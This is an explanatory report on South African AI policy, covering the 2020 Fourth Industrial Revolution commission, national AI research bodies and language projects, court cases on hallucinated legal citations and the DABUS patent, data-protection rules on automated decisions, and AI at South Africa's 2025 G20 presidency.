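# South Africa's AI policy: the 2020 commission, the 2025 G20 presidency and the withdrawn national policy

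## The 2020 commission report and South Africa's AI research bodies

South Africa has been planning for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2019, when President Cyril Ramaphosa appointed a commission to advise the government on it. As of December 2026, the country has not adopted a national AI policy or passed an AI law. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) leads the work on a national policy.

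A South African policy of this kind usually begins as a framework or discussion document on which the responsible department invites submissions. Officials then draft the policy, and the minister takes it to Cabinet. If Cabinet agrees, the minister publishes the draft in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal, for a fixed period of public comment. The department then revises the draft and returns it to Cabinet for adoption. Cabinet approved the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) for comment over two sittings in March and April 2026. The minister gazetted it on 10 April with sixty days for comment, but withdrew it before it got past that stage.

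Even if adopted, the policy would not by itself place duties on a company or private person. The minister published the draft under section 85(2)(b) of the Constitution, which empowers the President and Cabinet to develop and implement national policy. Such a policy guides government departments, their budgets and the rules they write. Imposing duties on private parties requires an Act of Parliament or regulations made under one. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies therefore described its draft as a basis for regulations and "potentially future AI legislation".

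### The commission and its diagnosis

The Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution had 30 members, according to the South African Government's *President Cyril Ramaphosa receives Presidential Commission Report on 4IR* (2020). The Presidency's *Presidential Commission on 4IR presents recommendations to President Ramaphosa* (2020) states that they came from academia, business and civil society and began work in May 2019. Ramaphosa chaired the commission, and his deputy was Tshilidzi Marwala, an engineer who worked on AI and was then vice-chancellor of the University of Johannesburg. The commission handed over its report in August 2020, Cabinet approved it in September, and the minister gazetted it on 23 October.

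Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, popularised the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" (4IR) in 2016. The South African government uses it as an umbrella term for AI, robotics, data and related technologies, and for their economic effects. The commission therefore covered AI alongside 3D printing, drones, biotechnology, blockchain and many other subjects.

The Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution started its *Summary Report and Recommendations* (2020) from poverty, unemployment and inequality. In the 2019 competitiveness ranking the commission used, South Africa came 60th of 141 countries overall and 46th for its capacity to innovate, but it did worst on skills and health. The commission concluded that human capital was the biggest constraint on the country's competitiveness. It also called the decline of water and energy services the greatest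 single threat to South Africa's development. Coal produced 85% of the country's electricity in 2016.

They criticised the government's Industrial Policy Action Plan for favouring industries largely unrelated to what the state bought, which left the state with no direct way to influence them. They also wrote that the plan did not treat science and technology as an explicit concern of industrial development, and that it spread investment over many fields without a finite list of priorities.

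The Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution (4IR) based its case for organising policy around the 4IR largely on timing. South Africa had not shared fully in the three earlier industrial revolutions, and the commissioners blamed an "interrupted history" of exploitation and exclusion. Most of the new technologies were still young, so a latecomer could help develop them instead of only buying them. The government was short of money, but it was the country's largest buyer, and its orders could create a first market for new local firms. The commission warned that local industries would fall behind if the country waited, but also that moving fast without regard to inequality could widen it.

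Ian Moll, an education scholar at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, rejects the premise that a fourth industrial revolution (4IR) is under way. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2022), Moll drew up criteria from the history of the first industrial revolution. By these criteria, an industrial revolution must bring new technology and also transform the labour process, workplace relations, community life and the world economy. Moll argued that the changes of this century do not meet these criteria. Moll considers the 4IR better understood as an ideology than as a description of events, which would mean that a government planning for it is planning around a slogan.

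The commission's own account of history partly supports Moll. It attributes computers, automation and the internet to the third industrial revolution, so the fourth looks like a continuation of the third. The label also did practical harm, because almost anything could fit under it. The commissioners made seven key recommendations and then listed more than sixty others, including a regional satellite, a digital state bank and virtual-reality training for doctors. They had criticised the industrial plan for lacking a finite list of priorities, but they did not produce one themselves. Moll's criticism does not undermine their argument about the state's buying power, which does not depend on whether there is a fourth industrial revolution.

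### What became of the recommendations

The gazetted document contains a short report and a long one, and their lists of recommendations differ. Ministers and journalists have generally spoken of eight priorities, as in SAnews' *4IR Commission Report Recommendations gazetted* (2020), and this is the count in the short report. Chapter 9 of the long report numbers seven:

- 9.2.1: invest in human capacity
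- 9.2.2: build infrastructure, and own some of it
- 9.2.3: create platforms for citizen participation
- 9.2.4: establish an institute for AI, data analytics, blockchain and cybersecurity
- 9.2.5: own the government's strategic data and secure citizens' data
- 9.2.6: offer incentives to future industries
- 9.2.7: update regulation

The short report has no separate item for citizen participation. It adds a state-led research programme in advanced manufacturing and new materials, and a council to coordinate the whole strategy.

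On skills, the commission wanted short, stackable qualifications that people could collect throughout their working lives, and it asked for a redesign of the training system as a priority project for 2020. Some training followed. *Adopting artificial intelligence for all citizens* (Chiwewe and Marivate, 2025) lists a digital skills programme for 500,000 participants among the country's main steps on AI. In the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Annual Report for the 2024 / 2025 Financial Year* (2025), the minister, Solly Malatsi, reported computer laboratories and courses for thousands of young people in townships and rural areas. The redesign seems to have lagged. In 2026 the department proposed a national AI skills strategy and micro-credentials, much as the commission had done six years before.

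The commission recommended that the state own hyperscale data centres, fibre networks and undersea cables. A national data centre was still a proposal in the 2026 draft policy.

Law reform moved slowly too. The commission asked for science training for legislators and a review of several Acts, including those on space, disaster management and the weather service. It also drew attention to the Copyright Amendment Bill, which was then awaiting the President's signature. In April 2026 the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies still listed it as a Bill, and wrote that South Africa lacked dedicated legislation for risks such as algorithmic bias. Data policy moved further. The department has a national policy on data and cloud computing and reported progress on a plan to implement it. Ziyanda Ngcobo, a lawyer at the firm Webber Wentzel, had argued that agile policy and regulation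 would need to follow the commission's report, but South Africa has not yet finalised either for AI.

The commission's roadmap placed the coordinating council before the detailed plans for skills, data and infrastructure. The council was meant to bring departments, business, labour and universities together and stop them duplicating one another's work. It does not seem to have become established. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' 2026 draft gave seven existing bodies a role in AI, including the Human Rights Commission and the Industrial Development Corporation, but none of them was a 4IR council. The draft proposed a new National AI Commission or Office to coordinate policy. Malatsi had already conceded in the department's annual report that the department had struggled to implement and monitor the commission's strategic plan on time.

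### The AI Institute

The AI institute was the recommendation that the government most visibly carried out, but the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution had more than one idea of what it should be. In the body of the long report, the commissioners called for legislation to set up a public-private partnership that would build capacity in neural networks, language processing and computer vision, and deal with ethical issues as they arose. Basic research would stay with the universities. They also wanted the institute to "partner with TensorFlow", although TensorFlow is a software library, not an organisation. In the recommendations chapter, they described a "creative" institute that might, among other things, use blockchain to pay musicians their royalties within 24 hours. In the short report, they said that the state needed its own research and implementation capabilities,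 for use in fields such as health, farming and energy, and that the institute should also train people.

In 2022 the DCDT formed a partnership with two universities. The University of Johannesburg's *South Africa's new National Artificial Intelligence Institute can help transform our economy* dates the founding of the Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa to 30 November 2022 and describes its purpose as providing a common base for applying AI across industries. Minister Khumbudzo Ntshavheni was to launch it with the vice-chancellors of the University of Johannesburg and the Tshwane University of Technology, according to the South African Government's *Minister Khumbudzo Ntshavheni launches Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa*. Marwala, the commission's deputy chair, was vice-chancellor of the University of Johannesburg, so he was now host to the first product of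 the commission's report.

The institute works through hubs at universities. AI Expo Africa's *South Africa launches more Artificial Intelligence Hubs* lists the first three: Johannesburg in 2022, Tshwane in 2023 and the Central University of Technology in February 2024. *SA opens Africa's first military-focused AI hub* (Mzekandaba, 2024) reports that the fourth opened on 3 May 2024. This hub, the Defence Artificial Intelligence Research Unit, is at the South African Military Academy in Saldanha, on the west coast, where Stellenbosch University has its faculty of military science. The South African Government's *Minister Mondli Gungubele launches fourth hub of Artificial Intelligence Institute* gives the unit's aim as helping the country "maintain strategic advantage and national security", whereas the commission had in mind projects in health, farming and energy.

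Tinyiko Maluleke, the vice-chancellor at Tshwane, called the institute "by far the most strategic" of the commission's eight recommendations, ITWeb reported. His praise should be weighed against the fact that his university was hosting a hub. In August 2025 Malatsi counted the institute's "successful operationalisation" among the year's achievements in the DCDT's annual report. Less than eight months later, the department's 2026 draft proposed reviewing the institute's mandate and ensuring that it had enough money and staff. The draft misnamed it the "Artificial Institute of South Africa". It also called for "creative AI, big data analytics, blockchain, and cybersecurity" capacity, repeating the commission's 2020 wording almost unchanged. The proposals suggest that the institute's budget was not secure, and its purpose seems about as unsettled as it was when the commission wrote.

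### The Centre for AI Research and the ethics of AI

The Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAIR), a national network of university research groups, dates from 2011, well before the commission met. It now spans nine universities, including Cape Town, Pretoria, Stellenbosch and Sol Plaatje, and its subjects include machine learning, adaptive systems, speech technology and AI ethics. The science department funds it, not the DCDT. In an answer to Parliament reported by iAfrica, the science minister, Blade Nzimande, put state investment at R484 million over four years. That sum covers CAIR and a wider platform for research on digital technologies, which also works on blockchain, so it is not a budget for AI alone. The platform received R98.5 million in 2025/26.

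Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria who leads CAIR's ethics group, chaired the international expert group that prepared the first draft of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. UNESCO's member states adopted it in November 2021. Under the recommendation, which is not legally binding, states should protect human rights and keep people responsible for what AI systems do, and AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. The DCDT later listed UNESCO's principles among the benchmarks for its draft policy.

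The stress on interconnection has a counterpart in ubuntu, a southern African tradition of thought often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other people. Cindy Friedman applies ubuntu to robots in *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots* (2022). In ubuntu, being fully human is a moral achievement that people reach through relationships of equality, reciprocity and solidarity. Friedman argues that a robot cannot take part in such relationships, however human it looks, so if robots crowd out human company, people lose the relationships through which they would have become better. On this account, the harm is to the user's character, and it would remain even if the robot worked perfectly and leaked no data. A critic could reply that a robot which relieves an exhausted carer may leave more room for human company. Friedman objects to robots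 replacing human relationships, so whether the objection applies depends on how people use them.

### The Indaba and Masakhane

Two other networks developed with little help from the government's plans. The Deep Learning Indaba is a yearly gathering for teaching and research in machine learning, named after the isiZulu word for a meeting to discuss a serious matter. A group of African researchers from universities and companies such as DeepMind held the first one at the University of the Witwatersrand in September 2017, with about 300 people. They wanted Africans to build AI as well as use it, when African institutions were almost absent from the field's leading conferences. The Indaba moved to Stellenbosch in 2018 and Nairobi in 2019, and met in Kigali in August 2025. Smaller national meetings, called IndabaX, are now held in many African countries. Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *Government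 sets target for 'revised' AI policy* that two of the Indaba's founders, Benjamin Rosman and Vukosi Marivate, sit on the expert panel, chaired by Rosman, that is advising the minister on the new draft policy.

Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu, took on a problem the commission had also noticed. The commissioners observed that a word processor underlines a Xhosa word in red, as if it were a mistake. Software can only work with languages that exist in digital form, and they wrote that Afrikaans had kept up but South Africa's indigenous languages had not. They recommended that a government task team, with a budget, begin digitising African languages no later than 2021. Masakhane's volunteers, who started in 2019, had published results by then.

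Wilhelmina Nekoto, Marivate and several dozen co-authors described the method in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020). Machine translation normally needs large collections of sentences paired with their translations, which did not exist for most African languages. Masakhane therefore opened the work to anyone who spoke one of these languages, with or without training in the field. Newcomers joined online and received a ready-made program that could run on free computing services. They each chose a language, trained a translation model on whatever paired text existed, and shared the model and its score. Other participants helped them fix problems. Speakers of the language then judged the translations, because an automatic score can miss errors obvious to a reader. The project produced benchmarks for more than 30 languages and human evaluations for about a third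 of them.

Much of the paired text used in this approach was religious, because missionaries and churches had done so much of the translating, and a model trained on it may do badly on a clinic's instructions. Later projects created new data. For *MasakhaNER 2.0* (2022), David Adelani and colleagues had speakers of 20 African languages, including Setswana, isiXhosa and isiZulu, mark dates and the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. The team then tested how well a model could find names in a language for which it had seen no labelled examples. Developers usually train such a model on English, but training on the best-suited language instead raised the score by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale. Data in one African language can therefore be useful for another, which matters in South Africa because it has nine official Bantu languages.

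Larger grants followed in 2025. In July, Google announced $3 million for Masakhane as part of a package of support for African AI. The Gates Foundation gave $2.2 million to a separate project, African Next Voices, which recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria. Marivate led the South African part. Both grants came from American donors, whereas the language task team that the commission had wanted would have drawn on South African public money.

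General-purpose chatbots can now handle many African languages without a purpose-built system. *IrokoBench* (Adelani and colleagues, 2024) tested that year's models on logical inference, school mathematics and general knowledge in 17 African languages, including Sesotho, isiXhosa and isiZulu. The models did markedly worse than in English or French, and the best open model trailed well behind GPT-4o, the best commercial one. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the scores are out of date, but one result is still instructive. Some of the larger models closed part of the gap when the questions were first machine-translated into English, which suggests that they could do more of the reasoning than their scores showed and that difficulty with the language lowered their scores.

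## How existing law has been applied to AI, 2021 to 2026

Disputes about AI began to reach South African regulators and courts while the government was still planning its AI policy. With no AI statute to apply, they used older laws on personal data, patents, legal practice and competition. The law firm Pinsent Masons regards the data protection law as the closest the country comes to regulating AI, because one section covers automated decisions.

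### Automated decisions under POPIA

South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (2013), known as POPIA, governs how public and private bodies handle personal information. Most of its provisions took effect on 1 July 2020, and organisations then had a year to comply. Section 71(1) restricts a decision that meets three conditions:

- It has legal consequences for a person, or affects the person "to a substantial degree".
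- It rests solely on the automated processing of personal information.
- The processing is meant to produce a profile of the person, covering for example performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability, location, health, preferences or conduct.

POPIA does not define "substantial degree". Refusing someone a job would probably meet the test, but choosing which advertisement to show them probably would not. The profile requirement narrows the section further by excluding software that rejects a form because a field is blank, since that software has not assessed the applicant. Companies as well as individuals can rely on the section, because POPIA protects both.

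There are two exceptions. The first allows such decisions in connection with entering into or carrying out a contract, if the organisation either grants the person's request or takes appropriate measures to protect their legitimate interests. Those measures must include letting the person make representations about the decision and explaining enough of its underlying logic for them to do so. The second allows decisions under a law or code of conduct that specifies its own protective measures.

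Webber Wentzel's *Artificial Intelligence has POPIA implications* gives the example of a scoring system that refuses a bank loan without any employee looking at the application. The score is a profile of the applicant's creditworthiness, and the refusal substantially affects the applicant, so section 71(1) applies. The bank can invoke the contract exception, but because it has not granted the applicant's request, it has to hear the applicant's objections and explain how the system reached its result. POPIA does not specify how detailed the explanation must be.

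If the system instead sends the same score to a clerk, who clicks a button to confirm the refusal, the bank can argue that the decision no longer rests solely on automated processing. If that is right, the applicant loses the rights to make representations and to receive an explanation of the logic. The National Credit Act would still entitle the applicant to ask for the dominant reason for the refusal, but not to a reconsideration.

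It is unsettled whether a clerk's click is enough to make the decision a human one. A clerk who reads the payslips and has the authority to overrule the system has plainly taken a decision, but one who confirms hundreds of refusals a day without opening a file has done little more than the software did. The European Union's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, and held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A South African court could adopt that reasoning but is not obliged to.

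Scholars also disagree about whether section 71 prohibits these decisions outright or only gives people a right to object to them. If it is a prohibition, the bank breaks the law as soon as it takes the decision without safeguards. If it is only a right to object, the section has no effect until the applicant complains, and many applicants will not know that the decision was automated. The phrase "may not be subject to" seems to favour reading it as a prohibition.

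The Information Regulator's *2025/2026 Strategic Plan* (2025) describes the Regulator as an independent body, accountable to the National Assembly, that monitors and enforces compliance by public and private bodies. It can investigate a complaint and issue an enforcement notice ordering an organisation to change its practice. Breaching section 71 is not in itself an offence, but ignoring an enforcement notice is, and the Regulator can then fine the organisation up to R10 million. For a large bank, an order to stop using a scoring system would probably cost more than the fine. People can also sue for damages.

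The Regulator does not appear to have enforced section 71 against anyone, so the interpretation of "solely" is still left to textbooks. It has given advice on AI more generally. According to *POPIA and AI* (2026), from the legal publisher Juta, the Regulator's chairperson, Pansy Tlakula, argued at a webinar in May 2026 that POPIA should remain the legal backbone of AI regulation, with AI-specific rules to complement it. The draft policy had proposed new AI regulators a month earlier. Juta also warned organisations in July not to assume that POPIA stops applying once data is in a model. It advised them to check the personal information in prompts and logs as well as in training data, and to test outputs for accuracy and bias.

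Other regulators have started to examine AI. LEX Africa's *Code Red to Code Regulated* (2026) lists a report on AI by financial regulators among the developments of 2025, along with amended POPIA regulations and draft regulations on health data.

### The DABUS patent

In July 2021, South Africa became the first country to grant a patent that named an AI system as the inventor. The applicant, Stephen Thaler, was the American developer of the system, called DABUS. He had filed matching applications in many countries to test whether a machine could be an inventor. The patent was for a food container based on fractal geometry, according to IPWatchdog's *DABUS Gets Its First Patent in South Africa Under Formalities Examination* (2021). According to Adams & Adams' *South African Patent Office’s Recent Grant of a Patent for an Invention* (2021), the entry under "inventor" is DABUS, with a note that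 an AI had generated the invention autonomously.

The Companies and Intellectual Property Commission, which runs the patent office, accepted the application on 24 June and published the acceptance on 28 July. In South Africa, publication amounts to grant, according to Creamer Media's *DABUS the rise of the inventive machines* (2022). The office checked only whether the applicant had submitted the required forms properly, whereas patent offices in many other countries first examine whether an invention is new and inventive. The formalities include naming an inventor, but South African patent law does not define "inventor". Morrison Foerster's *AI as a Patent Inventor* identifies this gap as one cause of the grant.

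Courts elsewhere had to decide the question, and Thaler eventually lost in all three of the countries below.

| Country | Ruling on the DABUS applications |
|---|---|
| Australia | A Federal Court judge accepted an AI inventor on 30 July 2021. The Full Court unanimously reversed that ruling in April 2022, and the High Court refused to hear an appeal. |
| United States | The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held in August 2022 that an inventor must be a human being. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2023. |
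| Britain | The Supreme Court held in December 2023 that an inventor must be a natural person, and that owning DABUS did not entitle Thaler to patents on its output. |

Many patent specialists thought the South African office had made a mistake. The Conversation's *In a world first South Africa grants a patent listing AI* reports this criticism and notes that the office had not explained its reasons. Lawyers writing for TechSmart added that someone who is not the inventor may apply for a patent only after acquiring the right from the inventor, and that Thaler had lodged no proof of having done so. It is hard to see how he could have, since a machine cannot own a right or sign it over. They thought the existing Act did not allow for AI inventors, though they did not reject the idea in principle.

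Donrich Thaldar and Meshandren Naidoo, two South African legal scholars, defended the grant. IPKat's *Artificial Intelligence system as inventor in South African patent application* (2021) summarises their argument. South African courts consider the purpose of an Act as well as its wording. If patent law is meant to encourage innovation, and the Act does not confine "inventor" to human beings, a court could read the word to include a machine whose owner would otherwise have no protection for what it produced. This is a reasonable argument for a future court to consider, but it does not show that the patent office reasoned in this way.

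The grant therefore establishes that an application naming an AI as inventor can pass a check of formalities. It is not a ruling that an AI can be an inventor or that the container was new. A judge would have to decide what "inventor" means in South African law only if someone asked a court to revoke the patent, which anyone can do.

### Lawyers and hallucinated citations

More often, AI came before judges because lawyers had filed hallucinated citations, which are AI-generated references to cases or papers that do not exist. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text, and legal citations are easy to imitate because they follow a strict pattern. In South Africa, for example, "[2023] ZACC 40" refers to the Constitutional Court's fortieth judgment of 2023. A model that has not retrieved a real judgment can fill in this pattern with plausible parties, a court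 and a number, and City Lawyer points out that the result may look entirely authentic. Asking the chatbot whether the case is real is not a reliable check, because it generates its answer the same way.

*Parker v Forsyth* (2023) was an early South African example of lawyers relying on fictitious cases supplied by ChatGPT. The court found no intent to mislead and only warned the lawyers to do their own reading.

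Judges became stricter in *Mavundla v MEC*, decided in Pietermaritzburg in January 2025. The applicant, a KwaZulu-Natal politician, wanted leave to appeal in a dispute with the provincial government. His lawyers cited nine cases, seven of which did not exist, and cited one of the two real ones incorrectly. A candidate attorney (a trainee) had done the research. Deneys' *How unverified research and AI shaped a High Court judgment* notes that neither the supervising attorney nor the advocate who argued the case had verified it.

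The trainee denied using ChatGPT, so Judge Elsja-Marie Bezuidenhout tested it by entering one of the suspect citations, as Mawson (2026) describes in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*. ChatGPT wrongly replied that the case existed and was relevant. It also confirmed another case that the court could not find, and supplied the name of a judge. The test showed that ChatGPT could not be trusted to verify a citation, but it did not establish where the lawyers had found theirs. GroundUp's *Lawyers in deep trouble for using AI to draft court papers* quotes the judge as saying that the real source remained "unknown", although she thought it was probably AI. She ordered the law firm to pay the costs of two extra hearings out of its own funds and referred its conduct to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers.

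The lawyers in *Northbound Processing v. SA Diamond Regulator* (2025) admitted more. Northbound had asked the High Court in Johannesburg to make the precious metals regulator release a refining licence. While writing the judgment, Acting Judge DJ Smit discovered that two cases cited in Northbound's written argument did not exist. They could have decided the case had they been real. The opposing attorney then found two more incorrect citations.

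Northbound's junior advocate first told the court that the team had filed the wrong version of the document. When Smit asked directly about AI, the junior advocate confirmed that the citations appeared to be hallucinations. Short of time, he had used Legal Genius, a subscription service that advertised itself as "exclusively trained on South African legal judgments and legislation". A model trained only on genuine judgments can still invent citations, because it learns the pattern of a citation and can fill it in wrongly. The senior advocate had given the document only a "sense-check".

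The lawyers argued that nobody had relied on the false cases in oral argument. Smit replied that judges often depend more on the written argument, and that even a negligent error of this kind could amount to serious misconduct. He accepted that the lawyers had not meant to deceive the court, but still referred them to the Legal Practice Council. In both cases the judges sanctioned the lawyers, and in this one the client still won an order for the release of the licence.

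Rules for the legal profession have followed slowly. In July 2025, *AI misuse shakes South African courtrooms* (Ndlovu, 2025) reported that the Legal Practice Council was developing a policy on AI. More than a year later, the Law Society of South Africa's *The Changing Legal Landscape* (2026) found that neither the Legal Practice Act nor the Council's code of conduct addressed AI. The society promised its own guidelines within months. Until then, it advised lawyers to check every citation against the original judgment and to keep client information out of public AI tools unless they had anonymised or otherwise protected it. The duty not to mislead a court already covers false citations, whatever their source, so new rules would mainly help with confidentiality, training and supervision. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *South Africa AI Justice Atlas* found no systematic or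 mandatory training in the use of AI in the justice system.

### Judges and arbitrators who use AI

In 2026 false citations also appeared in rulings and in the government's draft AI policy. The opponent or the judge can catch a false citation in a lawyer's argument, but once it is part of a ruling, the losing party has to go to another court to have it corrected.

In July, three employees of the Matjhabeng municipality told the Labour Court that the chairperson of their disciplinary hearing had issued a ruling in which all but one of the authorities either did not exist or did not support his point. Moyo (2026) reports in *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts* that the municipality defended the ruling, arguing that its legal principles were sound and that the chairperson might have had other cases in mind. The employees had given him a chance to explain the citations, but he had not.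 Judge K Allen-Yaman could not verify several of them. She did not decide whether AI was responsible, but halted the hearing until a court could review the rulings.

*FJL v TGO*, decided on 31 July, concerned a High Court judgment in a dispute between two parents over their children's schooling. An acting judge had ordered that the children stay at their private school for the time being. The father's lawyers identified 11 errors in the judgment, and a senior law librarian confirmed them. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* counts 12 in the appeal court's list. Some errors were wrong references for real cases, and others were quotations combined from several judgments. One case, cited five times, did not exist.

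The acting judge had not yet given an explanation. Broughton (2026), in *Acting judge told to explain possible AI ‘hallucinations’ in judgment*, reports that Judge Ingrid Opperman considered AI the most plausible source of the invented case but did not find that he had used it. She thought it improper to question him without the parties present and referred the matter to the Legal Practice Council. Acting judges are usually practising lawyers, and it is unclear whether the Judicial Service Commission, which disciplines permanent judges, has authority over them.

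The father's lawyers wanted the case reheard. The Supreme Court of India had recently held that a decision reached with hallucinated material is no decision at all, which would have supported them. Opperman did not adopt that rule. The appeal judges considered the merits themselves, agreed with the acting judge's order and dismissed the appeal. The Indian rule would better deter careless judges, but it would also penalise a parent who had won on the merits and had no part in the error.

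Opperman added that she would have found a breach of section 34 of the Constitution, the right to a fair hearing before a court, if she could have concluded that a machine was the true decision-maker. Her remark is not binding, because the decision did not depend on it. Webber Wentzel agrees that the Constitution requires a human judge but doubts that a litigant could prove a breach. Judges' drafts are confidential, and courts presume that judges keep their oath. The father could point to an unusually strong set of errors, but even those did not establish how they had arisen.

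In October, the Labour Court was harsher on a commissioner of the Commission for Conciliation, Mediation and Arbitration, the state body that handles workplace disputes. He had allowed six former Post Office workers to proceed with a challenge to their dismissal, although the Post Office was in business rescue, a procedure that shields a struggling company from legal proceedings. The one Constitutional Court judgment he relied on did not exist, and the reference he gave, [2023] ZACC 40, belonged to a case about immigration and spousal visas.

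Broughton (2026), in *Labour Court Slams CCMA Commissioner for Relying On AI Hallucination*, reports that Acting Judge Sean Snyman inferred that the commissioner had used AI without checking its output. Snyman called the ruling a "nullity" and stopped the arbitration. The law on business rescue barred the workers' claim anyway, so the judgment does not amount to adopting the Indian rule. The workers can pursue their claim once the Post Office leaves business rescue.

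Judges have also used AI openly. In *Absa Bank v Masina*, decided in August 2026, a customer in arrears on a Mercedes-Benz claimed that the bank had not credited some payments. Judge J Wentzel-Thompson had ChatGPT reconcile the customer's records with the bank's ledger, disclosed this in the judgment and reported checking the result. The customer had to return the car. Reconciling payments is a safer use of AI than finding case law because the judge has both sets of records and can check the answer against them, though an omitted payment would still be easy to miss.

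Judges do not yet have rules on such uses. Their conference resolved in July 2026 that a committee should finalise a draft policy on permitted and prohibited uses of AI. Mawson found the policy still unfinished in October, after judges had raised concerns about governance and data security. According to press reports that Webber Wentzel cites, the draft would require judges to disclose any material contribution by generative AI and name the tool. Judges in England and New Zealand have no such general duty. Disclosure would help litigants challenge a judge's use of AI on appeal, although concealed use would still be hard to detect.

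### The inquiry into news and digital platforms

News publishers also complain that developers train AI models on their articles, and that chatbots and search engines then summarise the news, so readers have less reason to visit the sites where publishers sell advertising and subscriptions. Publishers could try to sue for copyright infringement, but no South African court appears to have decided whether training a model on news articles is lawful. The Competition Commission took up these concerns in a wider inquiry into the power of search engines and social media over news. *Five key takeaways from the Competition Commission report into Big Tech* (Bird, 2025) dates the start of the inquiry to October 2023 and its final report to 13 November 2025.

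In its provisional report of February 2025, the Commission proposed that Google pay South African media between R300 million and R500 million a year for three to five years, and suggested a possible levy on platforms that did not cooperate. Google objected that it earned very little from searches for news. Google's final package was worth R688 million over five years, or about R138 million a year, less than half the lowest annual amount first proposed.

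Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, offered advertising credits, which publishers can use to promote themselves on Meta's platforms but not to pay journalists. Daily Maverick's *Competition Commission report on Big Tech and media offers scant hope* dismissed the offer as half-hearted. By settling for less, the Commission obtained money that Google was willing to pay and reduced the risk of years of litigation. But Google's payment is general support for local media and does not set a price for using articles to train models or answer readers' questions.

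## The 2025 G20 presidency, African AI diplomacy and computing capacity

South Africa chaired the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, from 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025. This gave its government a chance to influence what other countries agreed about AI. The G20 has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or budget for projects. The chair chooses the themes, runs the meetings, invites guests and drafts the texts. Members normally adopt a declaration by consensus, but it is a political promise without legal force. The chair cannot make anyone pay for an initiative, and the next chair can drop it.

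South Africa began its 2025 G20 presidency with four priorities: disaster resilience, debt reform, finance for the energy transition, and critical minerals. AI was not one of them, but it had a place lower in the G20 structure, which by Dialogue Earth's count had 22 working groups and 13 engagement groups (forums for business, think tanks and others outside government).

### The AI task force

Earlier G20 chairs had discussed AI mainly in the working group on the digital economy. South Africa kept that group and added a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development. In *3rd meeting of G20 task force on AI, data, governance and innovation*, Deputy Minister Mondli Gungubele said the reason for a separate body was that AI was coming up in the groups on health, education, climate and even tourism, and he wanted one place to track it and keep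 the G20's language on it consistent. He also wanted to leave behind "durable frameworks, not just declarations".

The task force met in Gqeberha and then in Limpopo before ministers gathered in Cape Town on 30 September 2025. Farmer's Weekly's *G20 Task Force Three* describes three workshops, on access to data, ethical uses of AI, and using AI to narrow the scientific divide between Africa and richer regions. The organisers planned to finish with a ministerial statement.

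The negotiations ended without a joint text, so South Africa issued a chair's statement in Cape Town, a weaker document that the host can issue on its own authority. Research ICT Africa's *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* (2025) blames unnamed "key G20 Member States" for withholding support. Research ICT Africa, a South African think tank, helped the government prepare the agenda, so it had a stake in the outcome but also saw the negotiations closely. By its account, the hosts had tried to widen the G20's discussion of AI from privacy and security to the whole supply chain, including the labour of miners and content moderators and the energy and water that data centres use.

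The G20 chair's statement, *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), includes little of that supply-chain agenda. It deals mostly with access to data, AI in public services, scientific cooperation, deepfakes and datasets in local languages. It affirms that each jurisdiction may regulate AI in its own way. It also welcomes two 2024 United Nations resolutions, one sponsored by the United States and the other by China, which suggests some care not to take sides.

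### The Johannesburg declaration and AI for Africa

G20 leaders met in Johannesburg on 22 and 23 November 2025 without the United States. The American government had accused South Africa of persecuting its white minority, which South Africa denies. The United States also pressed other members not to endorse the summit declaration, and only Argentina complied, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Trump's 2026 G20 Agenda*. The rest adopted the declaration on the first day.

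The G20 leaders' declaration (G20, 2025) has four paragraphs on AI. In two of them, the leaders reaffirmed the non-binding 2019 G20 AI Principles, recognised the UN's role in international cooperation on AI, and listed a dozen matters that governments must address for AI to be trustworthy. Safety is sixth on the list, between regulation and human oversight. The other two paragraphs cover the presidency's own initiatives.

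The AI for Africa Initiative, which the African Union developed with the South African presidency, is a "voluntary platform" for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union. Members can use it to offer African countries computing power, training, datasets and infrastructure. The drafters in Cape Town had written "We will promote access to computing power", but the leaders wrote only that they "encourage the promotion of access" and that contributions of money and technical help should be voluntary. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, runs the second initiative, the Technology Policy Assistance Facility, which helps governments write AI policies by drawing on other countries' experience. The Cape Town meeting had "welcomed" the facility, but the leaders only noted it.

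Nobody therefore owes AI for Africa anything. BMZ Digital.Global's *AI for Africa Conference 2025* (2025) puts the continent's share of projected worldwide AI investment at 0.3%, and reports that Germany welcomed the results of the launch conference, but mentions no German pledge. Several other funders did announce sums around the G20 meetings or soon afterwards:

- Britain put £1 million into a £2.75 million programme to test which AI tools bring real benefits in Africa and Asia, according to the UK Government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*. It presented this explicitly as support for AI for Africa.
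- The United Arab Emirates promised $1 billion for African AI at the summit. Africa Sustainability Matters' *Inside the UAE’s $1B AI deal announced at the G20* describes this as a framework for data centres, computing access and training over the long term, not a single payment.
- The G20's business group announced a $100 million fund for start-ups, but WeeTracker's *First G20 Summit On African Soil Delivers USD 100 M Startup Fund* notes that it still had to find its main investors.
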